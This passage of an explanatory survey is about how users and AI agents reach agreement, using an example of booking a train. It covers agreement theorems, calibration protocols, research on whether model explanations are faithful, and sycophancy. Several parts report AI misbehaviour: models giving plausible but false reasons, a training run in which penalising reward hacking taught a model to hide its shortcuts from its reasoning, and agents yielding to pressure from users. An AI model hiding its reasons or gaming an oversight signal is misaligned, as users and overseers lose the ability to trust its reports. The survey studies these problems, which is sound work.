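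To prove this, let C be the set of situations still possible given everything that is common knowledge. The agent's evidence divides C into smaller groups, and in each group the agent would give the same probability q, since otherwise q would not be common knowledge. The probability of a late train given C is the average of the agent's probabilities over these groups, so it is also q. By the same argument, the user's number r is the probability of a late train given C. With a shared prior there is only one such probability, so q = r.

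### Taking turns

Aumann's theorem does not explain how the posteriors become common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied this in 1982. They showed that if only finitely many situations are possible, two people who take turns announcing their posteriors will agree after a finite number of rounds, according to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024).

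For example, suppose there are nine equally likely kinds of morning, numbered 1 to 9, and the 07:40 is late on kinds 3 and 4. The agent can tell only whether the morning is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The user can tell only whether it is in the group 1–4, 5–8 or 9 alone. Each knows which kinds the other can tell apart. Today is kind 1.

| Message | Chance of a late train | What the other party can conclude |
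|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent | 1/3 | It isn't 7, 8 or 9 |
| 2. User | 1/2 | It is one of 1 to 4 |
| 3. Agent | 1/3 | It isn't 4, or the agent would now be certain |
| 4. User | 1/3 | Nothing new, and they agree |

The agent's second message repeats its first, but it still changes the user's mind because it shows that the agent kept its number after hearing the user's. The exchange must end for much the same reason as Dennis and Oren's dialogues. An announcement can change someone's estimate only by ruling out possibilities, and there are only nine.

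Real situations have far more than nine possibilities, so a bound that depends on their number is of little practical use. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Scott Aaronson removed this dependence by requiring only approximate agreement with high probability. Two parties are in ε-agreement when their estimates differ by at most ε. Aaronson proved that two parties with the same prior reach ε-agreement with probability at least 1 − δ after 1/(ε²δ) messages, up to a constant factor.

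This bound is the same however much the parties know. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) illustrates it with two experts estimating next year's unemployment rate. Telling each other everything they know would take years, but exchanging estimates can bring them to agreement much sooner. They can do this without giving exact numbers. In one of Aaronson's protocols, each expert says only whether their estimate is "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an onlooker who had heard only the conversation would estimate.

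Progress toward agreement may not be steady. Frongillo and colleagues cite Aaronson's warning that two parties can nearly agree for many rounds and then suddenly disagree sharply. A user and an agent whose estimates briefly happen to match may therefore still have information to share.

### Which premises people and AI agents fail

A user and an agent are unlikely to have the same prior. Suppose the 07:40 train is late one morning in twenty if the line is reliable and one morning in three if it isn't. The user starts out 90% sure that the line is reliable, and the agent 50% sure. Both then learn that the train was late today. By Bayes' rule, the user should now be 57% sure that the line is reliable and the agent 13% sure. They have the same evidence and have both reasoned correctly, but they still disagree. Repeating their estimates won't bring them closer, because neither has any evidence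 that the other lacks.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, thinks even two people are unlikely to share a prior. Nayebi suggests that AI models' priors may still be close to ours on average, because the models learn largely from what people have written.

People also don't revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, because they tend to hold on to what they already believe and favor evidence that supports it. Language models don't follow the rule exactly either, and for most real questions the calculation would be too long for anyone to carry out. The agent may be dishonest, for instance if the booking site pays it a commission. The agent's number also isn't common knowledge if the user may have skipped the message.

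Even if all the premises held, the theorem would settle only part of the dispute about the trains. It applies to questions such as whether the 07:40 will be late. Two parties can agree on how likely that is and still choose different trains because one cares more about sleep.

### Agreement from a good track record

Collina and colleagues place a requirement on each party's track record instead of assuming a shared prior and perfect reasoning. Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

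The model and the doctor discuss a new case every day. They take turns giving estimates, starting with the model, until two successive estimates are within ε of each other. Both then learn what happened. A user and an agent could do the same each morning to estimate the chance that the 07:40 will be late.

The requirement is a stricter form of calibration called *conversation calibration*, which also takes account of what the other party has just said. For a given round of the conversation, let aₜ be the agent's estimate on day t, uₜ the user's estimate in the round before, and yₜ the outcome, which is 1 if the train was late and 0 if it wasn't. The agent is conversation calibrated if, for every pair of values v and v′,

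Σ (aₜ − yₜ) = 0,

where the sum runs over all days on which aₜ = v and uₜ = v′. For example, on the mornings when the user said 10% and the agent answered 30%, the train must have been late 30% of the time. The same condition applies to the user with the roles reversed. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior would satisfy it in the long run, but so can much simpler forecasters, because it involves only the two latest estimates and not the whole conversation.

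The proof that such parties soon agree uses squared error, the square of the difference between an estimate and the outcome. Suppose that on 100 mornings the user said 10%, the agent answered 30%, and the train was late 30 times. The total squared error of the user's estimates is

30 × 0.9² + 70 × 0.1² = 25,

and that of the agent's is

30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3² = 21.

The difference of 4 equals 100 × (0.3 − 0.1)². In general, when a calibrated party responds to an estimate of v′ with v on n days, the total squared error falls by n(v − v′)². If the two estimates still differ by at least ε, the error falls by at least ε² per day.

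As long as the parties still disagree on more than a fraction δ of all days, each further round lowers the average squared error over all days by at least ε²δ. That average starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times. With ε = δ = 0.1, the parties are within ten percentage points of each other on at least 90% of days after at most 1,000 rounds.

The exact bound is 1/(ε²δ − β), where β is an error term that shrinks as the number of days grows. Once β is at most half of ε²δ, the bound is at most 2/(ε²δ), or 2,000 rounds. That would be impractical for estimates about a train, but the proof suggests that the real number should be much lower. Someone who always says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, which can be reduced by 0.001 at most 250 times, rather than 1,000. If the parties start at 0.22 and even their combined information couldn't bring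 them below 0.20, at most 20 such reductions are possible.

The number of days required is a bigger problem. To guarantee that β is small enough, Collina and colleagues need on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. At one train a day, that is 2.7 million years. The guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of outcomes, so ordinary cases may need far fewer days, but it does not cover a user's first few weeks with an agent.

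### Calibration of the machine and of the person

Designers can use a procedure from Collina and colleagues to turn any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated agent. In the first round, the agent gives the original model's estimate unchanged. For later rounds, it groups past days by round and by the range in which the user's last estimate fell. It keeps a separate record of its own errors for each group and uses that record to choose its next estimate. The agent's calibration error then stays small in the long run, whatever the user says.

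A calibrated agent also cannot end every conversation by repeating the user's number. If the train is late on 30 of the 100 mornings when the user gives it a 10% chance of being late, an agent that also said 10% on those mornings would not be calibrated.

Assuming that the user is calibrated is weaker than assuming that the user is a perfect Bayesian, but no procedure enforces this calibration, and Collina and colleagues did not test whether people satisfy the assumption. Suppose the user says 10% every time, whatever the agent answers. On the 100 mornings above, the total squared error falls from 25 to 21 when the agent speaks and rises back to 25 when the user does. The two never agree, despite the agent's good record.

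People may also find it easier to say "take the 07:40" than to give a probability. In a second version of the protocol, the parties exchange recommended actions instead of numbers. They agree when each thinks the value of the other's choice is within ε of the best one's, where values range from 0 to 1. Each party's underlying estimates must be right on average for every pair of actions the two recommend in successive rounds.

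The informal bound for this version is 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1. The exact bound, for a long enough series of days, is 1/(εδ) + 1, or 101. The bound is lower here because each round of disagreement raises the average value of the recommendations by at least ε per day still in dispute, whereas squared error falls by only ε². It also doesn't depend on how many different outcomes matter for the decision.

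This version assumes that the agent knows how much the user values each outcome. An agent that wrongly believed the user didn't mind getting up early would compare the trains using the wrong values. Exchanging recommendations can settle how often the 07:40 is late, but the agent has to learn what the user wants in some other way.

### Agreement that wastes information

Two parties can agree immediately and still miss an answer that they could have worked out together. Suppose each sees a different independent bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both must estimate the probability that the bits differ. Each knows only one bit, so both say 1/2. They agree at once, although they would know the answer for certain if they shared their bits.

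The same thing could happen on the user's trip. Say the city has a north and a south station, and the company has a north and a south office. The agent knows which station the train goes to, and the user knows which office the meeting is in. If every combination is equally likely, both will say there is a 50% chance of a long walk. They can repeat this as often as they like without learning anything. If the user instead says "the meeting is in the north office", the agent can tell from that one message whether the walk will be long.

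Both parties in this example satisfy every condition so far. They can share a prior and reason perfectly, and they can be conversation calibrated because the walk is long in half of the cases where both say 50%. Agreement therefore implies accuracy only under an extra condition. An estimate is accurate here if it is close to the one the parties would reach by pooling all their evidence.

Frongillo and colleagues found one such condition, which they call rectangle substitutes. Let V(A) be the amount by which learning the agent's evidence would lower the expected squared error, and let V(A | U) be the same amount for someone who already has the user's evidence. The condition is

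V(A | U) ≤ V(A).

In other words, one party's evidence must be worth no more to someone who already has the other party's evidence than to someone who doesn't. This must also hold whenever the parties have narrowed down what each might have seen. If the user and the agent both looked at the same punctuality table, the condition holds because the second look adds nothing. It fails badly in the example with two bits, where V(A) is 0 and V(A | U) is 1/4.

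When the condition holds, if the two parties' final estimates are close to each other, they are also close to the pooled estimate. If g is a quarter of the average squared gap between their final estimates, the average squared distance between either party's estimate and the pooled one is at most 10 × g^(1/3).

This guarantee is weak unless the parties agree almost perfectly. If their estimates typically differ by 0.1, g is 0.0025 and the bound on the squared distance from the pooled estimate is about 1.36, which is useless because the squared distance can't exceed 1. To guarantee a typical distance of 0.1 from the pooled estimate, g would have to be one in a billion, which is a typical gap of about 0.00006 between the parties' estimates. The parties may do much better than this in practice. If the condition fails slightly, the bound rises only by the amount of the failure.

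Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) weaken the condition further in *Collaborative Prediction*. They compare the parties' predictions with those of a chosen set of rules that use both parties' information. Their "weak learning" condition requires that whenever one of those rules beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's information also beats the constant guess, even if only slightly. This condition fails for the long walk, because the station and the office together determine the answer but neither helps on its own.

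The condition does hold for linear rules, which multiply each piece of information by a fixed weight and add up the results. For example, the expected delay might be ten minutes if it is raining plus five if the railway is short of staff, where the user sees the rain and the agent sees the staffing. Collina and colleagues give a protocol in which the parties exchange only predictions, yet in the long run those predictions are as accurate as those of the best linear rule that uses both parties' information. The protocol requires a stricter form of conversation calibration, in which neither party could have done better by applying one of their own simple rules to the days when the two gave a particular pair of estimates.

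They also prove a version for perfect Bayesians with any shared prior. This version is consistent with the two-bit example, where the best linear rule is to say 1/2 every time, and the parties match that rule while still knowing nothing about the answer.

A single exchange of estimates isn't always enough to match the accuracy of pooling the user's and the agent's information. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which the best predictions from the user's information, from the agent's and from both together are all linear, but no way of combining the two first estimates is as accurate as pooling. An agent that averaged its first estimate with the user's would therefore lose accuracy that further rounds might recover.

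Collina and colleagues present exchanging predictions as an alternative to explanations, which can be ineffective or misleading. This alternative is attractive when the evidence is hard to put into words, as with the doctor's impressions of a patient. But an explanation can convey information that no prediction can. When the user's facts and the agent's facts matter only in combination, the user and the agent need to tell each other those facts.

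### The cost of agreeing on many things

Nayebi asks how much communication people and AI agents need when they start from different priors and have many separate tasks to agree on. For one person, one agent and one task, Nayebi gives an upper bound of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. D can be enormous. If a task depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible states, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

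The first term, D, accounts for ruling out states until the two parties' beliefs fit some common prior. The proof assumes that the parties' announcements will keep ruling out states as long as they disagree. This assumption looks too strong. In the earlier example, the user and the agent had seen the same late train and still disagreed about the line. Neither could rule anything out by repeating a number, so they would need new evidence about the line.

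Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that some problems need a minimum amount of communication under any protocol. Suppose two parties each hold a random number and have to agree on a scaled version of the sum. If one of them sends only t bits about their number, the chance of ε-agreement is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. To raise this to 1 − δ, they need

t ≥ log₂((1 − δ) / (2ε)).

For ε = δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 2.2, so three bits are enough to satisfy the bound. Exchanging three yes-or-no answers hardly makes it difficult to agree on one question, even though the parties in the proof share a prior.

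The obstacle is the number of tasks. Nayebi's lower bound for M tasks and N parties is of order M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, so one user and one agent would need at least two million bits for a million unrelated tasks. Nayebi concludes that people should be selective about what they try to agree on with AI systems. But many real tasks are related, so a single message such as "Never book a train before seven" may settle hundreds of future bookings. The factor N² also seems too high for large groups, though not for a user with a single agent, because it counts bits separately for every pair. In this problem, the parties could pass a running total from one to the next, and the number of bits would then grow only slightly faster than N.

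The results above assume parties who can do any calculation instantly. Aaronson also designed a protocol for parties with limited computing power, in which nobody who examined the conversation could tell them from perfect Bayesians. Nayebi extends it and calculates the number of computing steps for an extremely easy case, with two parties, a shared prior, one possible state and loose standards (ε = δ = 1/2). The formula gives a number with about 26 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. This is an upper bound for one method, and with only one possible state the parties have nothing to work out, so the figure reflects the method more than the difficulty of agreeing. Still, the theorem offers no practical procedure for imitating perfect Bayesians.

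### Prompting a group to reconsider

Groups solving a problem together normally exchange reasons as well as estimates, and a well-timed question can bring out facts the group would miss if it agreed too quickly. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests AI agents designed to interrupt a group with such questions. It measures both how much common ground the group builds and how well it does on the task.

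In one of the two tasks, the group sees four cards, such as A, D, 4 and 7, and a rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The group must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is A and 7, but many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. In a sample dialogue, the agent asks whether checking the 4 would reveal anything, and the group drops the 4 and settles on A and 7. In the other task, the group works out the weights of several blocks.

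Each group member was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o playing a person. Nath and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in six ways to serve as the intervening agents. Five of the training methods were standard, and the sixth, the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF), is specifically for this kind of intervention. The standard methods assume that a suggestion affects the group directly, but members may resist it or interpret it differently. Nath and colleagues therefore ran each agent both in normal groups and in groups instructed to modify every suggestion it made.

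Groups with the FAAF agent were the most accurate on the card task. By the stricter of two measures, normal groups with FAAF scored 0.485 and modifying groups with FAAF scored 0.526, compared with 0.418 and 0.474 for the next best agents. But the FAAF groups did not build the most common ground. They scored 0.201 (normal) and 0.196 (modifying), while the best scores were 0.210 and 0.201.

The table shows the results on the weights task. Common ground is the number of propositions the group shared at the end.

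| Training method | Common ground, normal | Errors, normal | Common ground, modifying | Errors, modifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.27 | 12.4% | 3.92 | 9.9% |
| PPO | 3.78 | 7.0% | 5.16 | 13.4% |
| Behavior cloning | 5.24 | 9.4% | 4.17 | 6.5% |
| DPO | 5.71 | 16.6% | 5.76 | 8.4% |
| IPO | 3.82 | 14.0% | 4.16 | 6.2% |
| FAAF | 5.14 | 7.1% | 8.30 | 7.8% |

The FAAF agent succeeded most clearly in the modifying groups, which ended with 8.30 shared propositions, compared with 5.76 for the next best agent. Its lead was almost the same after adjusting for accuracy, at 7.82 to 5.33. In the normal groups it ranked only third on common ground, although its error rate was close to the lowest.

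Nath and colleagues conclude that interruptions can deepen agreement by making a group clarify what it means. The figures give this some support, but greater agreement can come with more errors. Among the normal groups, those with the DPO agent built the most common ground and had the highest error rate, 16.6%.

The published results include no groups without an intervening agent, so they compare ways of training the agent but don't show that interrupting is better than staying silent. They also lack margins of error. Nath and colleagues name studies with real people as the next step. Such studies matter because people may find repeated questions annoying or give in just to finish the task.

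## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The agent gave the delays as its reason for avoiding the 07:40, but it might have booked the 06:10 only because that train came first in the search results. A stated reason is faithful if it describes what really produced the decision. A reason can be unfaithful without being a lie. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks a model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model, Qwen3-8B, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning, it attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. The show was as famous as before, so its place on the list must have mattered more.

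Fame is a plausible reason, meaning that a listener would readily believe it. It might even be a good justification, if the user wanted a story about something well known. Suppose the train agent really took the first result, and the 07:40 really is late one morning in three.

| What the agent could say | Plausible | Faithful | Good justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 07:40 is often late" | Yes | No | Yes |
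| "The 06:10 was first on the list" | Not very | Yes | No |
| "The 07:40 doesn't run on Tuesdays" (it does) | Yes | No | No |

Users mostly see only the first of these qualities. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may lead people to accept a recommendation without showing them what the recommendation was based on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that such explanations can hide a model's faults, such as relying on an accidental pattern in its data.

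### Whether it is pointless to dispute an unfaithful reason

If the delays had nothing to do with the booking, disputing them may seem a waste of time. The argument runs as follows:

1. The stated reason played no part in producing the decision.
2. A challenge to the stated reason changes only that reason.
3. So whatever did produce the decision stays as it was, and the agent will do the same again.

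The first premise is often too strong. An agent may have been influenced by both the delays and the order of the results, but have mentioned only the delays. Disputing the delays would then remove only part of the cause.

The second premise is doubtful for language models, because everything in the conversation so far affects what they write next, including their own stated reasons. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a test that depends on this. A model answers a question with its own explanation in its context, then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. In a new session, the model answers again with the edited version. If its answer changes to match, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. This test seems lenient, since a model could follow any explanation without having used the original one to reach its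 decision. But a change does show that a stated reason can affect a model's later answer.

A user can therefore hold an agent to a reason even if the agent made it up. If the agent says it avoided the 07:40 because of delays, the user can show that the train is punctual and ask the agent to book it. The user can also judge the claim on its merits. If the 07:40 is late one morning in three, that counts in favor of the 06:10, however the agent chose it.

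The argument is right that this may fix only one booking. When the agent searches again next week, it may book the 06:10 again if that is still the first result, and give some other reason. To stop that, somebody has to find out about the list.

Even a correct explanation of the task may not fix a model's mistake. Karvonen and colleagues studied an error that Gemma-3-27B made about a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the answer as 2 to 9, apparently because the names "max" and "min" suggested a range. Renaming the numbers "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. But when the researchers kept the old names and added a comment explaining what the two numbers did, 73% of responses were still wrong.

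### Rules and generated text

Some agents are built so that their explanations match how they reached their decisions. Dennis and Oren's agents, for example, log the plans and beliefs behind each action, so an explanation copied from the log describes the steps that led to that action. The log doesn't record why a programmer gave one plan priority over another. A system that computes its decision from an argument graph can also accurately explain how the decision followed from the graph, though not necessarily how the graph was built.

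A language model has no such log. When a user asks why it booked the 06:10, it generates an answer the same way it generates any other text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these answers are unlikely to come from real introspection. It also points out that asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision, and that the same model may give different answers and explanations when it gets the same input twice.

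Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike an explanation written afterward, this reasoning can influence the answer, but it can still leave out part of what shaped it. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson is "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of those 29, the model planned the timeline in its reasoning without mentioning how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. A reader of the reasoning could not have seen that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson was overriding the request.

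Mirsky and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of agent, so that a language model proposes interpretations and an explicit record stores beliefs, goals and the evidence for them. This record would make the agent's explanations faithful only if the agent used it to make decisions. Otherwise, the explanations would be neater, but users would have no more reason to believe them.

### Planting an influence

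Researchers can't observe a language model's real reasons directly, so they introduce one and check whether the model mentions it, an approach Miles Turpin and colleagues made well known in 2023. Usually, the model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a cue, such as a suggested answer. If the cue changes the answer, it was part of the cause, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues found that models almost never mentioned the cue.

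In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the test to reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, and used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reuses their design. One hint says that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and another says that the model chose it in an earlier conversation. Others reorder the options so that this answer always comes first, put it in hidden data labeled as the answer key, or say that the automatic grader expects it. All six hints to a question suggest the same wrong answer, so any difference in results between them comes from the kind of hint. The hints in *Lie to Me* are worded more explicitly than Anthropic's, which may make models more likely both to follow them and to admit it.

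Karvonen and colleagues ran a version in which the models did not reason in writing before answering. Half of the test used moral dilemmas from Reddit with the user's opinion added, and half used exam questions with cues such as the professor's. The researchers then asked each model why it gave its answer. They counted how often it named the cue, separating cases where the cue had changed its answer from cases where it would have given the same answer anyway. Each figure in the table is based on 150 cases. "Trained" models had learned from thousands of earlier investigations into the causes of models' behavior.

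| Who explains the answer | Opinion named when it mattered | When it didn't | Exam cue named when it mattered | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3.5-397B's answers | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

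After training, the small model looks far more candid than the original, but it names the cue almost as often when the cue made no difference as when it did. Its mentions of the cue are therefore little evidence that the cue affected its answer. Only the larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some degree, and it still often got them wrong.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into the model's own chain of thought, instructing it to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups have used his name. In a more extreme version, the stated reason is hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning changes models' answers, but they don't admit this when asked.

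These tests are becoming less useful for strong models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a cue has to influence a model's answer before leaving it out of the explanation counts as unfaithful, and cues influence the best models less and less often. Planted cues are also unusually easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that raised faithfulness by 35 percentage points when researchers planted cues, but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

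### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues test faithfulness without a trick, by checking whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose the agent says it chose the 06:10 train because the 07:40 is often late. A user who believes this should expect it to book the 07:40 on a line where that train is punctual.

The researchers gave 18 models descriptions of people, for instance a heart patient or an employee who might quit, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. Other models, the predictors, then had to guess the first model's answer for a slightly different person, with and without reading the explanation. The two people came from real data and differed in at most two features. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

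NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Explanations that mislead the predictors make NSG negative.

All 18 models' explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. They helped most with judgments about diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas about a self-driving car (6%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reasons were that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it had the car swerve into the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, and for GPT-5.2 the figure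 was about 8%.

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The other model had no access to the first model's internal workings, yet its explanations scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the answer. The remaining two to four percentage points are weak evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack.

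Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit in harder cases, which were odd behaviors and mistakes from real conversations, such as the error about randomNum. Five predictors, from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with the models' own explanations than with the conversation alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The two studies are compatible because a yes-or-no judgment about a patient usually depends on a few features that the model can identify, whereas a mistake often comes from something the model has not detected. Users most want an explanation for mistakes of this kind.

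*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as the predictor can bypass the explanation and predict from what it already knows. Mayne and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also ran the test with human users, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

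A model can also propose a test of itself by naming a small change to the question that would reverse its answer. Researchers then make the change and check whether the answer flips. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the answer flipped 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. The study also measured how small the changes were, which matters because a drastic change proves little. "I'd have booked the 07:40 if your meeting were at noon" is surely true, but it doesn't show whether delays affected the choice. Mayne and colleagues found that model size helped only among weaker models, so the trend may not continue.

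### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make stated reasons less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

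During training, the model's use of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1), while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

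This was a single small run, which Google did not use for any released model. But in a similar run that kept the reasoning out of view, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

The same thing could happen with an agent that learns from its users' approval. Few users would like to hear "I took the first result" or "the booking site pays a commission", and most would accept "the 07:40 is often late". If approval of the explanation is part of the reward, an agent can increase its reward by changing how it chooses trains or how it explains its choices. Changing the explanations is usually easier, and users would then hear more appealing reasons without getting better bookings.

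Hiding the chain of thought from users might not prevent this. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on puzzles while penalizing certain words only in its final answer. The note suggests that the penalty can spread to the reasoning because reasoning that avoids a word makes an answer without that word more likely, so training that rewards such answers also reinforces the reasoning that came before them. A developer who wants honest reasons would do better to reward explanations that help predict what the agent does, as Mayne and colleagues propose, than ones that users like.

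### Checks that don't depend on the agent's word

Users can test an agent's reason in three ways without trusting the agent. The simplest is to ask for evidence they can check, such as a link to the railway's punctuality figures. Mirsky and colleagues want interfaces to keep such links for this purpose. The figures can settle whether the 07:40 is often late, but not whether the delays were the reason for the booking. Mirsky and colleagues also note that selected facts can sway a decision even if all of them are true. An agent that wanted to sell the 06:10 could give accurate figures for the 07:40 and leave out that the 06:10 is late just as often.

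Next, the user can ask for a prediction: "Which train would you have booked if the 07:40 were always on time?" The answer can turn out to be wrong and isn't evidence by itself, so the user has to compare it with what the agent does when the case comes up. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own behavior, and the models did so about as accurately as Claude Opus 4.8 could from the same conversations. But a model trained on the record of another model's behavior predicted that behavior just as well as the other model did. A second agent with access to the log might therefore answer the user's question as well as the agent that made the booking.

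The best check is to run the decision again with the disputed premise changed. The agent should only propose a train this time, not buy a ticket. Suppose a user runs the same request ten times in each of four versions:

| What the user changes | Runs in which the agent picks the 06:10 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The figures now show that the 07:40 is always on time | 10 |
| The 07:40 is on time, and the user prefers not to arrive early | 10 |
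| Only the order, with the 07:40 first on the list | 1 |

The second row alone would not have shown that the delays were irrelevant. The agent gave two reasons, and if each was enough by itself, removing one would not change the booking. In the third row, both are removed and the booking still does not change. The fourth row shows the real cause. Some causes also have an effect only in combination. In the randomNum example, replacing either "max" or "min" with a neutral name prevented most of the errors.

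One run of each version is not enough because a model's choices vary between runs. If an agent picks the 06:10 seven times in ten whatever the figures show, there is a 21% chance that it will pick the 06:10 before a change and the 07:40 after it (0.7 × 0.3), making it look as if the change mattered. With five runs of each version, the agent would pick the 06:10 every time before the change and the 07:40 every time after it by chance only about once in 2,400 tries. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs per version for their evaluations, and a full investigation cost them one or two dollars. That is too much trouble for one ticket, but it is a small expense for an agent that books travel for a whole company.

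Reruns can test only causes that somebody has thought of and can change in the prompt. A commission built into the agent's training would not show up in any of the four versions. Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labeled features, and none led to better predictions than reading the conversation did.

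A rerun should also start in a new session, with the change stated as plainly as any other fact. A user who instead replies "I don't believe the 07:40 is ever late" changes both the information about the train and the agent's information about what the user wants to hear.

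## Giving way to arguments or to pressure

A user who says "I don't believe the 07:40 is ever late" may be drawing on years of commuting or just want the later train. The agent should change its view only as far as the remark is evidence that it was wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when an agent gives way to what a user seems to want and neither evidence nor argument warrants it.

### How far a challenge should move an agent

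Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(challenge | agent right) / P(challenge | agent wrong)

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the 07:40 is often late, so its odds are 9 to 1. The table shows three challenges the user might make, with invented figures for how much more likely each one is when the agent is wrong than when it is right.

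| Challenge | Likelier when the agent is wrong | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Equally likely | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| "That isn't my experience" | 3 times | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| "The railway's site has it on time on 29 of the last 30 mornings" | 20 times | 9 to 20 | 31% |

"Are you sure?" should not change the agent's confidence in its claim if the user asks it equally often about right and wrong answers. After the remark about experience, the agent should keep its claim but state it less firmly, and perhaps look up the figures. After the remark about the railway's site, it should drop the claim.

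Repeating an objection adds no evidence. If an agent counted "That isn't my experience" as new evidence each time the user said it, its confidence would fall to 75%, then 50%, then 25%, although the user had told it only one thing. A question that contains no evidence can still be useful, because it may prompt the agent to check its work, and whatever it finds is new evidence.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared language models with this ideal. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then told it what a second, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was. If the second model is right 70% of the time, it disagrees 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as often when the first model is wrong as when it is right. A model that was 90% sure of its answer should therefore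 drop to about 79% when the second model disagrees. The models gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice. But they also changed their first answer less often when they could see it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13% of cases when the answer was visible and in 33% when it was hidden.

### Yielding, refusing and conceding only in words

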